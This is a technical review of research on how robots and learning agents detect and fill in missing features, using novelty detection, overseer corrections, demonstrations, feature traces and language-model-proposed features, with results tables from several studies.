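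Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table gives accuracy on a mix of familiar images and images from NINCO, a collection of unknown objects that researchers checked for overlap with ImageNet. A detector had to identify familiar images correctly and reject unknown ones, using a threshold set on separate images. PostMax is the previous leading method.

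| Network | Largest logit | Maximum softmax | PostMax | COSTARR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.641 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

The improvement is consistent but modest, and negligible on ConvNeXtV2-H. Much of it comes from comparing the original features with the category average. On a related measure, a Hiera-H version that used only the original features scored 0.809, compared with 0.812 for the full method and 0.784 for PostMax.

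COSTARR also tends to reject familiar images that the network has misclassified, because it compares them with the wrong category's average. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that this may be useful in practice. For missing features, the more important limit is that COSTARR starts from the last layer. If an earlier layer has discarded the flashing lights, the ambulance and the van have the same C(x) and the same score.

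### What a detector with the raw input can catch

A detector that works directly on the camera image avoids this limit, as long as the camera captured the difference. Flashing lights change the pixels even if the agent has no feature for them. But a new advertisement on a bus, an unusual cloud or a dirty lens also changes the pixels. In the two-number example above, G is 0.4 whether the unused number records an ambulance's lights or a sticker on its door, so G doesn't show whether the difference matters.

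A very accurate model of which images are common is not enough either. Suppose a measurement averages 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a perfect model of those inputs gives them the same score. Yet a reading of 2 is about 7 times as common among novel inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar inputs. To score the two readings differently, the detector needs some information about the novel inputs.

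Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which kinds of novelty are relevant. Models of raw images sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the training images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in what the models have learned.

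False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a camera produces 10 images a second and a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones, it raises a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. A car that braked each time would be dangerous. Uber added its one-second braking delay because of false alarms. Requiring several flagged images in a row would remove brief errors, but the detector could still flag a harmless object, such as an unusual advertisement, for as long as it is in view.

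When Li and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about unusual images, detection improved on most tests, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on images with harmless changes such as noise. They also tried adding an "unknown" category, teaching a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

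A driving agent should ignore most of what is new on a road and react to the small part that changes which action is best. Neither the pixels nor the old training data identify that part, so the agent needs another source of information, such as people who label its mistakes.

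## Finding a missing feature through human feedback

A passenger can notice an ambulance that a driving agent has no feature for. If the passenger objects that the car should have pulled over, the agent learns something it couldn't have learned from a novelty score computed from its own features. But the agent still can't perceive the ambulance, so it has to predict from its limited features where similar objections are likely, or at least recognise that it doesn't understand this one.

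### What one label can prove

Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat the search for blind spots as a prediction problem. An overseer, who may be a person or a machine with better sensors, judges the agent's actions in the real world. The function A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s, and 1 if it is not. With π for the policy the agent learned in simulation, a represented state z is a blind spot if

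A(s, π(z)) = 1 for at least one real state s with φ(s) = z

One "unacceptable" label therefore proves that z is a blind spot, as long as the overseer is right, while an "acceptable" label only shows that the action was fine in one of the real states that look like z. If an ambulance is nearby on 5% of drives, the agent has a 36% chance of completing 20 drives without one nearby, which would give it 20 "acceptable" labels for a blind spot.

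The overseer can also demonstrate by driving the car while the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. This may be less work than monitoring the agent, but it makes the "unacceptable" labels unreliable too. The overseer might change lanes where staying in the same lane was just as safe, and the agent would wrongly count the difference as a sign of a blind spot.

### From noisy labels to requests for help

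The method has three steps:

1. **Combine the labels for each represented state.** A majority vote would call almost everything safe, because most labels are "acceptable" even in a blind spot. The researchers instead use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which alternates between estimating which states are blind spots and estimating how often each kind of state produces each label. When the overseer judges the agent's own actions, they fix the chance that a safe state gets an "unacceptable" label at zero.
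2. **Train a classifier.** It predicts from φ(s) whether a state is a blind spot, including states the overseer never judged. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could score well by calling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common.
3. **Choose a threshold.** Using data held back from training, they set the threshold so that the classifier flags about as many states as the training labels suggest it should.

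The agent then acts alone until the classifier flags a state, at which point it asks the overseer what to do.

The second step assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent already has, because the classifier uses the same φ(s) as the policy. For example, the classifier can flag a large vehicle close behind but can't identify it as an ambulance. If none of the agent's features correlated with ambulances, the classifier would have to flag every road or none.

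### Catcher and FlappyBird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two altered video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, and its features are the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly under it, but its features don't include the type of fruit. The game is designed to satisfy the correlation assumption, because a fruit's position indicates whether it could be bad.

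The table shows how well the classifier identified blind spots among states the overseer had not labelled. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, is high only if the classifier finds most blind spots and raises few false alarms. A strict overseer accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

| Feedback | F1, strict overseer | F1, lenient overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
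| Judgments of the agent's action in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| The overseer's own action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, then a review of each mismatch | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.461 | 0.520 |

The near-perfect scores come from feedback in random states, which people would not realistically give. Demonstrations and corrections follow a path through the game, so they miss many states.

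Corrections also cover different states from demonstrations. A skilled player moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations contain little about the dangerous area underneath it. The agent heads straight for that area because all fruit was good in its original game. Corrections start from the agent's own behaviour, so they provide labels where it is likely to go wrong. A lenient overseer increases this advantage by letting the agent get close to danger before stepping in.

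In FlappyBird, a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The agent learned to fly high and swoop down into the low gaps. In the altered game, some pipes are copper and make flying high dangerous, but the agent has no feature for what a pipe is made of. The next table gives the agent's reward and how often it asked for help.

| Agent | Strict: reward | Strict: asks | Lenient: reward | Lenient: asks |
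| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Learned from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

With a strict overseer and corrections, the agent asked in 21% of cases and got about half the benefit of constant help. The experiment didn't include an agent that asked equally often but at random, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments. If the benefit grew in proportion to the number of questions, random asking would have given about 21% of the benefit of constant help.

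Reviewing the demonstrations made the labels more accurate, but with a lenient overseer the agent did worse than if it had never asked. The overseer marked the opening states as safe because flying a little too high there does no immediate harm. So the agent didn't ask at the start and kept flying high into states that no demonstration had covered, where the more accurate labels were of limited use.

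The overseer in both games was a program that had the optimal policy for the altered game, so these tests include no human mistakes. The threshold also weighted missed blind spots and unnecessary questions equally. Where mistakes are serious, a lower threshold would make the agent ask more often and should raise its reward.

### Inferring which features an actor cannot see

A map of blind spots shows where an agent is likely to fail, but not which feature it lacks. Someone who knows the task well can sometimes infer the missing feature from the pattern of mistakes. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) automate this inference for any actor, human or program.

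Their model describes what the actor can't see with a list b, in which bⱼ is 1 if feature j is hidden from the actor and 0 otherwise. The actor fills in the hidden features with a guess, which gives an imagined state ŝ. It then takes the best action for ŝ, except that with probability η it acts at random. After watching the actor take actions aᵢ in states sᵢ, the observer calculates

P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · Πᵢ Σ P(ŝ | sᵢ, b) · π*(aᵢ | ŝ, η)

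where the sum runs over the possible imagined states and π* is the best policy with the random actions mixed in.

Suppose an actor should approach green objects and avoid red ones, and the observer sees it approach five red ones in a row. Three explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Chance of approaching one red object | Chance of approaching all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees colour, acts at random 10% of the time | 5% | 3 in 10 million |
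| Sees colour, acts at random 40% of the time | 20% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Cannot see colour, guesses red or green equally often | 50% | 3 in 100 |

Colour blindness is the best explanation for the actor's mistakes. Extreme carelessness is less plausible, but still more plausible than a careful actor making them. A colour-blind actor needs a new feature or sensor, while a careless one needs practice.

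The researchers tested the method on a colour-blind agent that acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observed actions, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see its distance from the object but not the object's colour. It overestimated the rate of random actions as 40%, because a higher rate makes any mistake easier to explain. Estimating the rate still helped. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version of the method that assumed almost no randomness wrongly attributed many of the errors to additional blind spots.

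A second test used people in a mock kitchen. They had two minutes to memorise three recipes and then prepared 25 dishes, and nothing in the kitchen distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were errors, and fewer than a third of those involved salt or sugar. The method had to work out which ingredient locations, up to three of 14, a person couldn't identify. There were 470 possible answers, so guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time. The method was exactly right about 30% of the time. It also inferred that people had imagined the salt container held sugar.

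This approach requires an observer who already knows the full list of features and the best policy. It would suit a tester who can see everything in a simulator and wants to know what a trained pilot program is missing. But a tester who has never thought of ambulances won't include them in b.

### When no known feature explains a correction

A robot can check for a missing feature by testing whether the features it has explain what a person does, since it has no complete list to compare them with. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) call the result of this check *situational confidence*.

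They describe what a person wants with a cost C, where lower is better. It is a weighted sum of the robot's features with weights θ, plus the person's effort. The probability that the person gives the robot input u, such as a push on its arm, is

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C(u; θ))

If β is 0, the person acts at random, and if β is very large, the person nearly always does what is best according to θ. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance and picked the most likely θ, even if every θ explained the person's behaviour poorly. Bobu and colleagues estimate β as well as θ. β is high for a θ that explains the behaviour, so if β is low for every θ, the robot may be missing a feature.

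For physical corrections, the robot needs an estimate almost immediately. It compares the actual push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much people dislike effort.

For example, suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table, with k = 2 and λ = 1. Someone pushes the arm down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.5. The downward push alone would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in the formula is 9.25 − 9 = 0.25, and β̂ is 4. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, and β̂ is only about 0.06. Most of that push didn't affect the height, so the person probably wanted something else, such as keeping the coffee away from their clothes.

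The robot then updates its weights:

θ_new = θ − α · p · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

Φ is the total of each feature along a path, α is the learning rate, and p is the estimated probability that the known features explain the correction. Standard methods effectively set p to 1. With p = 0.1, the robot changes its weights a tenth as much. The researchers learned how p depends on β̂ by collecting corrections from 12 people whose goals they knew.

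### Tests with a robot arm

In the first tests, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for all 19 sets of weights it considered.

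The check failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. The blind-spot classifier needs known features that correlate with the missing one, but here the same kind of correlation kept the robot from detecting that a feature was missing. Adding the demonstrations that passed close to the laptop lowered the robot's confidence again.

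The check can also raise a false alarm. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the best path according to the robot's feature was to lower the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked poor. The robot identified the right feature once it had all 12 demonstrations.

In a study with another 12 people, the robot learned from corrections as it moved. Participants corrected the cup's height in two tasks and its angle in two others, and the robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When it lacked the feature, estimating β brought its final path significantly closer to the desired one than trusting every correction did, and its weights moved around less. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well.

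Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour with estimated β, but they didn't rate it as better at completing or understanding the task. This is unsurprising, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson without teaching it the right one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask when its confidence is low.

Missing features are harder to detect this way when a robot has many features, because some combination of them is more likely to fit any one correction by chance. Only a varied set of corrections would reveal that no single combination fits them all. The experiments used a handful of features, so they provide little evidence about robots whose features come from a large neural network. Low confidence could also mean that the model of how people behave is wrong, and the method can't distinguish this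 from a missing feature.

### Missing features and badly learned ones

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a robot may also have low confidence because it learned the right feature in a way that fails in a new setting. Suppose a vase stood on the laptop throughout training. If someone later moves the laptop but not the vase, the robot can't tell which of the two its "keep away" feature should follow. A robot that treated every such failure as a missing feature would keep adding new ones and could start learning from coincidences among them.

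Lourenço and colleagues' method uses a person's corrections near the object to work out which objects each learned feature depends on. If an existing feature is the problem, the robot extends that feature's training data to cover the new arrangement. It asks the person to teach a new feature only if none of the old ones fits. They tested the method on a simulated arm.

Corrections are hard to interpret partly because each one changes several features at once. Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop may also raise and tilt the cup it holds. An earlier method updated only the feature that changed most. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that the person change the scene instead, for example by moving the laptop, while the robot's movement stays the same. Only the moved object can then explain the correction.

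### Looking for neglected features in demonstrations

A robot can also look for missing features before anyone corrects it. Merker and colleagues observe that people are consistent about what they attend to. Suppose that in four demonstrations the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees, and passes the laptop at 10, 45, 25 and 60 centimetres. The variance is 0.33 for the tilt and 483 for the distance, which suggests that the person was concentrating on the tilt.

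These two numbers are not directly comparable, because they have different units and some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features, and record how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when they don't. For a possible set U of neglected features, they calculate

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) · Πᵢ P(variance of feature i | whether i is in U)

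and choose the most probable set. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so the method needs a short list. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork.

After the robot names the feature and receives new demonstrations, it learns from them with a high β for that feature and a low β for the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

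A simulated robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. It began with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and received up to five more. When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, asking about the features the method had identified worked better than asking about random ones. The advantage was smallest for height above the table, because demonstrations that neglected it often did well on it anyway. When the initial demonstrations neglected two features, the size of the advantage depended on the pair.

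Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. All of them knew the four goals: keep the mug level, low over the tabletop, away from the laptop, and away from people. The table shows how new demonstrations changed the learned reward function's score. On this scale, the best and worst available paths are 1 point apart.

| How the robot asked | Average change |
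| --- | --- |
| It asked for a demonstration without guidance | −0.018 |
| It first showed how it would do the task | −0.016 |
| It named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Only the request that named the feature helped, and its difference from the other two was statistically significant. But the gain was small and depended on the weighting. When the robot gave every feature equal weight, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score, by 0.017. This is probably because people focusing on the laptop became less consistent about the other features, and the robot wrongly inferred that they didn't care about those features. When the researchers applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mostly because the robot then knew what the person was focusing on.

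The robot's explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested only the request, not the detection method. The explanation's wording was also ambiguous. When it said the robot was "uncertain" about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. Participants found the three conditions about equally demanding. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

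### Targeted preference questions

Asking for more demonstrations requires more work from someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. Merker and colleagues therefore used preference questions in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where the person only has to choose between two movements.

The standard way to choose such questions starts from everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations, including mistaken conclusions about neglected features, and the robot can use its first few questions to correct them. The new method edits this starting belief before the robot asks anything. It keeps the conclusions about features the person demonstrated well, erases those about neglected features, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual rule of choosing the most informative question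 targets them.

Across 20 simulated settings, this method's reward was 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a sharp utensil. The demonstrations for that scene had not accounted for the distance to a person or whether the utensil pointed at them.

Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated robot carrying coffee. The edited starting belief and an explanation naming the uncertain feature each improved the learned reward, and the two together worked best. Explanations also lowered people's workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Physical demand averaged 3.8, compared with 31.7 for people who gave explained demonstrations in the earlier study, but the two groups' overall workload did not differ significantly.

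If the robot keeps telling people to attend to one feature, its performance can suffer. In simulation, when only one feature was neglected, explanations raised the reward over the first few questions, but the reward later declined. The robot could learn from the answers how to handle the neglected feature, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

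The study also gave the robot the correct division into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant features. In practice the robot has to infer this division, and its mistakes affect its questions. If it wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature, it discards what it had correctly learned about that feature and has to ask about it.

### Neglected features and absent ones

Both of these methods assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so they can find a feature the robot has neglected but not one missing from the list. In one demonstration of the preference method, a real robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen where a cat sits on the counter. The robot can detect its uncertainty about the cat because "distance to cat" is on its list. Without that entry, it couldn't calculate a variance or choose questions about the cat. The language-model filter doesn't help,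 because it only removes features.

A language model could also propose the candidates, which Merker and colleagues mention as one source of features. That would probably catch many ordinary omissions, such as pets. The robot would still need to compute each proposed feature from its sensors, and the model would have to propose the feature before it mattered. For anything left off the list, the robot depends on people objecting to what it does. Their objections can show that a feature is missing, but someone still has to identify it and teach it to the robot.

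## Adding features after the gap is found

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), when a robot cannot explain a person's correction, the person teaches it the missing feature separately. The robot then learns how much that feature should count. It could instead learn a new reward function from demonstrations of the whole task, but those would mix the missing feature with everything else the person cares about.

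### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

In one example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot's situational confidence is low, so it asks for *feature traces*, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the arm above the middle of the laptop and draws it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

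A small neural network φ learns the feature from the order of the states in each trace. People don't move the arm perfectly, so the method uses a probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ log[P(s ≻ s′) · P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers every pair of states in the same trace, where s is the earlier state. The second covers pairs of starting points from different traces, and pairs of end points. This second sum pushes the network to give all the starting points one value and all the end points another.

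Suppose a trace records the arm at 0, 10, 20 and 30 cm from the middle of the laptop. These four states make six ordered pairs. An untrained network that gives every state a value of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each pair. If φ becomes 0.9 at 0 cm and 0.1 at 30 cm, the loss on that pair falls to 0.37. If those values were swapped, the loss would be 1.17. A second trace in another direction adds six ordered pairs, plus one pair of starting points and one of end points. If the network gave the two starting points values of 0.9 and 0.1, that pair's loss would be 0.77, above its minimum of 0.69, so training moves the two values closer together.

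The person never has to say how much worse 10 cm is than 20 cm, which people find hard to judge. Each trace also yields many comparisons. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 states, and ten of that length give 7,500 comparisons.

The robot then adds φ to its feature set with a weight of zero. It goes back to the original push and updates the weight of the feature the push changed most, which should now be φ. Finally, it plans a new path.

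In this method the person supplies the feature, but the sensors must already record what it depends on. The network's input included the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table, so the laptop's location was available. Until the lesson is over, only the person's push keeps the robot away from the laptop. To teach the feature, the person must also put the robot in the states it should avoid. That is easy with an empty cup, but nobody could teach a car about ambulances this way on a public road. A virtual robot removes the danger, and partly for this reason *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* collects its traces in extended reality.

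### Traces compared with full demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns a reward from demonstrations and the raw state. They used a real seven-jointed arm in three tasks. In each, the robot had one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, but lacked a second relevant feature, which was distance from the laptop, the table or a person, depending on the task. The deep network also received the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces.

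The researchers checked the learned rewards at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward than the deep network's at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its error fell steadily as data increased, while the deep network's did not. The researchers accept that the deep network might catch up with many more demonstrations, but this would mean more work for the person.

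Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. Their features were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than an expert's, but a study this small could easily miss a difference. Rewards built on these features still beat the deep network, which had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

The study did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is identifying the missing feature. The researchers told participants which feature to teach and used expert corrections to set its weight. Someone who pushes a robot away in alarm may know that something is wrong without being able to identify what. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people could show an abstract feature such as comfort by moving a robot's arm.

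In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach every feature from scratch before demonstrating the task. This approach usually beat the deep network too, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### When a trace teaches the wrong feature

The network that learns from traces can itself learn shortcuts. When Bobu and colleagues gave it both the positions and the orientation of the arm, it relied on coincidental correlations between them, and some features got much worse. They tried selecting between the two kinds of input automatically. This method chose correctly about 85% of the time, and a wrong choice made the feature worse.

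Objects that stand side by side cause a similar problem. In one test from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, a cup stood next to the laptop, so whenever the arm moved away from the laptop, it also moved away from the cup. None of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop and kept the arm's path the same, a model built on the relations between the arm and each object learned nearly the right feature, but the original trace method still failed.

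In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The original method learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its input didn't record whether a cup was open. More traces would not have helped, since the input would still have been the same for both. Models that received the objects' attributes could distinguish the two, but a person had specified those attributes by hand.

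### Choosing the feature that explains interventions

A robot may already have sensor readings that its policy doesn't use. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) divides the available features into active ones, which the robot uses, and inactive ones. The robot searches the inactive features when it receives contradictory feedback.

Suppose a delivery robot asks permission to open closed doors, and the person approves half the requests. The robot only knows that the doors are closed, so the answers look random. If the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one, adding door size makes the answers predictable. The algorithm finds such features as follows:

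1. **Find a contradictory state.** The robot looks for a state and action it has met at least 30 times where it still can't confidently predict the person's response.
2. **Score the inactive features.** It calculates how strongly each one, or each combination, correlates with the responses in that state.
3. **Test the best candidate.** It trains a new predictor with the feature included and checks it on a quarter of the feedback, which it has held back.
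4. **Keep or reject it.** The feature becomes active if predictions improve by a set amount and no other state becomes contradictory as a result.

For example, suppose the robot has asked about 20 light doors and 20 heavy ones, and the person approved all the light ones and none of the heavy ones. Door weight then has a correlation of 1 with approval. If the person approved 14 of 20 blue doors and 6 of 20 red ones, colour has a correlation of only 0.4. But if every light door were blue and every heavy one red, both features would have the same correlation with approval.

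The researchers built this difficulty into a simulated campus. The robot began with two features: the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at crosswalks, door size, and whether a door opened by pushing or pulling. Door colour matched door size perfectly in one building, and 5% of the feedback was random.

The robot eventually chose the best level of autonomy in nearly every state when it made deliveries all over the campus. When it repeated one delivery, it never found the missing crosswalk feature, because it used only one crosswalk and the visibility there never changed. A robot that could not add features did much worse in both cases. On the repeated delivery, it chose the best level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited, even after receiving over 100 more responses.

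Of the methods in this section, this one is the safest before a missing feature is added. At every door and crosswalk, the robot must at first get approval or let the person do the job, so a missing feature takes up people's time but doesn't cause an accident. This works because the designers knew in advance that doors and crosswalks were risky.

The designers also supply the pool of features. Basich and colleagues prove that the contradictions eventually disappear if the robot and the person share the same finite set of features, the person is consistent, and the robot keeps encountering every case. If the person reacts to something outside the pool, the contradictions can remain. Contradictions that remain after the robot has tried the whole pool would at least be a useful warning that it probably needs a new sensor or feature.

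### Asking people which visual concepts matter

People can also choose among candidate features, but they need help. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, describe a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when asked for a glass one. Someone watching might mistakenly blame the coffee table. In a pilot study with five people, none did better than chance at identifying the relevant concepts from a list.

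Their method asks the person for one demonstration of the correct behaviour in the failed scene. It then edits the scene, for example by making the mug ceramic, and runs the robot's policy on the result. It looks for the smallest number of edits that satisfies

|aₜ(edited scene) − aₜ(person)| < ε at every step t

where aₜ is the action at step t. The person sees this *counterfactual demonstration*, in which the robot succeeds because the mug is ceramic, and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the method copies the person's demonstration with the mug edited into every available material and retrains the policy on the copies.

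Twenty people each tried to identify the cause of an agent's failure in 12 tasks, set in two grid worlds and a simulated tabletop. They succeeded significantly more often after seeing a counterfactual. The improvement was largest on the tabletop, where objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Retraining also took less data when it varied the concepts people had identified than when it varied concepts at random.

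The answers matter because this method removes distinctions. If someone wrongly says colour is irrelevant, retraining teaches the policy to treat all colours alike and creates a new gap. In tasks where the changed concept did matter, such as going to the blue object, people recognised this 79% of the time, and a 21% error rate is high for anything dangerous.

The designers supply the list of concepts and an image editor that can change each one. If the cause isn't on the list, the search finds no counterfactual, and the person can only conclude that something else went wrong. The process also starts only after the robot fails. In the study, a program supplied the correct demonstration, so the results don't reflect the mistakes people would make in their own demonstrations.

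### Features that language models propose

Language models can propose features that nobody listed and write the code to compute them. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) gives an example from a grid world where the agent sees a 7 × 7 area. The model wrote a function that checks the square directly ahead and returns 1 if it contains a key and 0 otherwise. If the resulting policy failed, the researchers described the failure in words and asked the model to try again.

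*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses people's spoken complaints to edit a robot's features. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code for it. If the person's concern seems broader, it may then replace distance to the laptop with distance to any electronic device. Finally, it removes features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl. The complaint shows which feature matters but not how much, so demonstrations determine the weights.

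The researchers compared this with an earlier method, from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), which can only add features. On a scale where the worst path scores 0 and the best scores 1, the earlier method scored 1.00 when the robot needed only a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one. The version with all three operations had consistently higher rewards overall.

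The 2024 paper found that when a language model was simply asked for features, it listed many irrelevant ones, which made the reward harder to learn. The paper's method did better by also using demonstrations, and it could recover two missing features one after the other.

Other researchers use language models mainly to discard information:

- **From the reward.** In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which parts of the state are irrelevant to an instruction, and training penalises the reward network for reacting to them. Giving the network the instruction alone was not enough, because it still learned coincidences.
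- **From the state.** In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), a language model selects the features a task needs. Policies trained this way on 50 demonstrations coped better with changed scenes than a standard imitation method designed to resist such changes.
- **From the image.** *LENS* (2026) asks a model that handles images and text which objects matter, then paints the others out of the robot's camera image.

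If the language model is wrong about what matters, these methods can create the kind of gap they are meant to prevent. An object that *LENS* has painted out cannot influence the robot's policy. In tests with this kind of policy, the model chose the objects once, before the robot started. That is reasonable for a short task on a table but would be dangerous on a street, where something relevant can appear later.

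Language models are also limited to what their input and general knowledge reveal. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot that releases an object too high above a surface because its depth estimate is wrong. A person notices immediately, but the error is hard to see in the camera images. People also suggested closing the gripper slowly so that a baseball wouldn't slip. This advice depends on physical properties that a picture doesn't show.

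Features that sound useful may add very little, so they need to be tested. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026), a language model proposed five features for each of several agent environments, and a statistical method kept those that helped with prediction. For web shopping, the proposals included the number of filters in use and whether a price had appeared. In most environments, removing all the proposed features changed the success rate by less than 2%.

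### Searching for features and rewards together

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) automates that testing. Its system, LIMEN, searches for an *interface*, a pair of programs in which one computes the agent's features and the other computes its reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a first version. LIMEN trains agents with it from scratch, measures how often they succeed, and asks Claude for an improved version based on the results. Each search tries 30 interfaces and keeps a varied collection of good ones to build on.

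The researchers used three grid-world tasks and two simulated robots, and retrained agents ten times with the best interface for each task. Success rates were 99%, 99% and 85% in the grid worlds, 48% for a four-legged robot that had to recover from pushes, and 45% for an arm that had to follow a moving target.

Jaswal and colleagues also searched for features alone and for rewards alone. Searching only for rewards gave 19% and 1% on the two harder grid worlds, where the agents apparently needed better features. On the arm, searching only for features gave 0%, but searching only for rewards gave 70%, well above the 45% from the joint search. The raw measurements were already good enough for the arm, and the researchers suspect that the model's long list of features made learning harder.

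Testing the proposals was essential. When the model wrote 30 interfaces without any feedback, their average success rate was 2.1% on the medium grid world and 0.8% on the hard one. The best interface from the full search reached 97% and 76% in the same kind of short test. The full search was still unreliable on the hard grid world, where three of five runs never got above 10%.

The researchers then made the robots' tasks harder:

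| Task | Change | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recover from pushes | Pushes twice as strong | 50.3% | 17.8% |
| Recover from pushes | Pushes more frequent | 50.3% | 10.3% |
| Follow a target | Target moves faster | 53.9% | 45.1% |
| Follow a target | Target follows a larger path | 53.9% | 29.9% |

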